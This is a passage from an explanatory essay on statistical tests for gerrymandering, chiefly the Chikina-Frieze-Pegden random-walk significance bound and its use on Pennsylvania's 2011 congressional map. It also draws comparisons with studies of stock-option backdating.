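A map can be drawn to favour one party without breaking any specific rule about how to draw districts. Under Pennsylvania's 2011 map, Democrats won 50.2% of the votes in 2012 but only 5 of the 18 seats. A lower court, whose reasoning appears in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania* (2018), considered that federal law required equal populations, among other things, but that explicit state rules hardly limited the legislature. Democrats tend to cluster in cities, which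 can lose them seats even when nobody plans it, so the seat count alone doesn't show that the map was designed to favour Republicans.

A natural baseline is a map drawn at random from all the valid ones, but nobody knows how to draw such a map. There are far too many to list, so researchers take a random walk, moving one small area at a time across a district boundary and keeping the change if the new map is still valid. After enough steps, the result should no longer depend on the starting map. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) explains that two large regions of possible maps may be joined only by a narrow neck, which a walk could take an extremely long time to cross. In Pennsylvania, several districts still seemed to be in the same general position after 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps.

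Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, found a test that doesn't require the walk to forget. It starts at the suspect map and gives every map on the walk a score, where a low score is a sign of gerrymandering. If the suspect map is in the lowest fraction ε of all the maps on the walk, then the probability of this happening to a randomly drawn map is at most

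√(2ε)

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see for a map that scores strictly lower than every other map on the walk. Suppose the first map is drawn at random from the baseline. Let q(m) be the probability that a k-step walk from map m never reaches a score as low as m's. The probability p that the first map has the strictly lowest score is then the average of q(m) over the baseline.

Now consider whichever map m comes at some later position. The walk is reversible, meaning that it has the same distribution read backwards, so the maps before m form a random walk away from it, just as the maps after it do. Neither walk has more than k steps, so each avoids scores as low as m's with probability at least q(m). The two are independent once m is known, so the map at this position is the strict lowest with a probability of at least the average of q(m)², and this is never less than p². But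 there are k + 1 positions and at most one strict lowest, so

(k + 1)p² ≤ 1

and p is at most 1/√(k + 1).

The square root is needed because we don't know whether the walk has explored the whole space. Being the worst of a trillion maps is significant at about one in a million, because all trillion may come from one small neighbourhood. Chikina and colleagues show that no test of this kind can do much better in general. On a huge circle of numbered points, a random walk of k steps left or right starts at its lowest point with probability roughly 0.4/√k, even though the starting point isn't special.

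Eight runs of the test on Pennsylvania combined four definitions of a compact district with two scores. One score measured how unevenly Democratic voters were spread across districts. The other was the gap between the median and the average Democratic share. Under one definition of compactness, the real map had the most uneven spread of the trillion maps on the walk. In another run, about 630 maps had a median gap at least as bad as the real map's, which gives ε = 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a probability of at most one in 30,000. Across the eight runs, the bounds on this probability ranged from about one in 4,000 to about one in a million.

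These figures rule out a map drawn at random under the stated rules. They don't show why the map was unusual, because an honest mapmaker trying to keep counties whole wouldn't draw at random either. The lower court found from the trial evidence that the legislature had deliberately favoured Republicans in some districts. Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* that an expert witness used the method in the 2018 case, in which the map was ruled an unconstitutional gerrymander.

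### What knowing the target saves

One map was enough because the observers knew what a partisan mapmaker would want and could calculate from past votes which maps would serve that aim. If they had had no idea of the target, no valid map would have looked suspicious. Clark and colleagues say that a state has more possible maps than there are atoms in the universe (around 10⁸⁰). Pennsylvania produces one map every ten years, and by the square-root rule for unknown patterns, an observer would need something like 10⁴⁰.

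To avoid fitting the target to the map, Chikina and colleagues chose two simple scores, one of which election researchers had used since the nineteenth century.

Knowing the target doesn't by itself explain why one map is enough when one grant isn't, because executives' wishes were no secret either. A map also involves far more choice than a grant date. Choosing a date within a 20-day month offers at most 4.3 bits, so a single grant on the best date can still look like luck. A map offers hundreds of bits, which leaves room for an extreme result in a single draw. With grants, the observer also has to wait for later prices to show which dates were good.

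The test can miss most biased maps even when it uses the score on which they were biased. Clark and colleagues made North Carolina maps that were deliberately biased on one of five scores, then ran a later version of the test with the same score. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues designed that version, which uses many walks from the same map, to separate how extreme a map is from how strong the evidence is (*Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, 2019). It caught 98% of the maps biased on partisan Gini, a score that averages the parties' unequal treatment over all possible vote shares, but only 10% of those biased towards safe seats and 0.5% of those biased on a measure of extra seats won. Clark and colleagues suggest that it missed so many because the last two scores take only a few values. Moving one small area rarely changes the number of safe seats, so the neighbouring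 maps look just as bad as the suspect one.

A cautious mapmaker could also avoid detection by taking a smaller advantage. If the map were only in the most favourable 1% of maps on the walk, the original test's bound would be √0.02, or 14%, which wouldn't convince a court.

Both cases are therefore poor evidence of how often steering goes unnoticed. They were discovered because the people involved took enough to leave a visible mismatch in records that somebody thought to combine. For backdating, we can at least estimate how much individual investigations missed. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of companies, or about 2,270, manipulated grants, while a count from March 2007 found 257 companies that had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. However, their estimate covers only the pattern they were looking for.

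They also counted every grant equally, whatever its size. An executive could have put large grants on the cheapest days and small ones on expensive days. The dates as a whole would then be no better than chance, but most of the options would have a low exercise price. Only a record that included the number of options in each grant would reveal this pattern. Heron and Lie found that manipulation was more common when companies granted more options.
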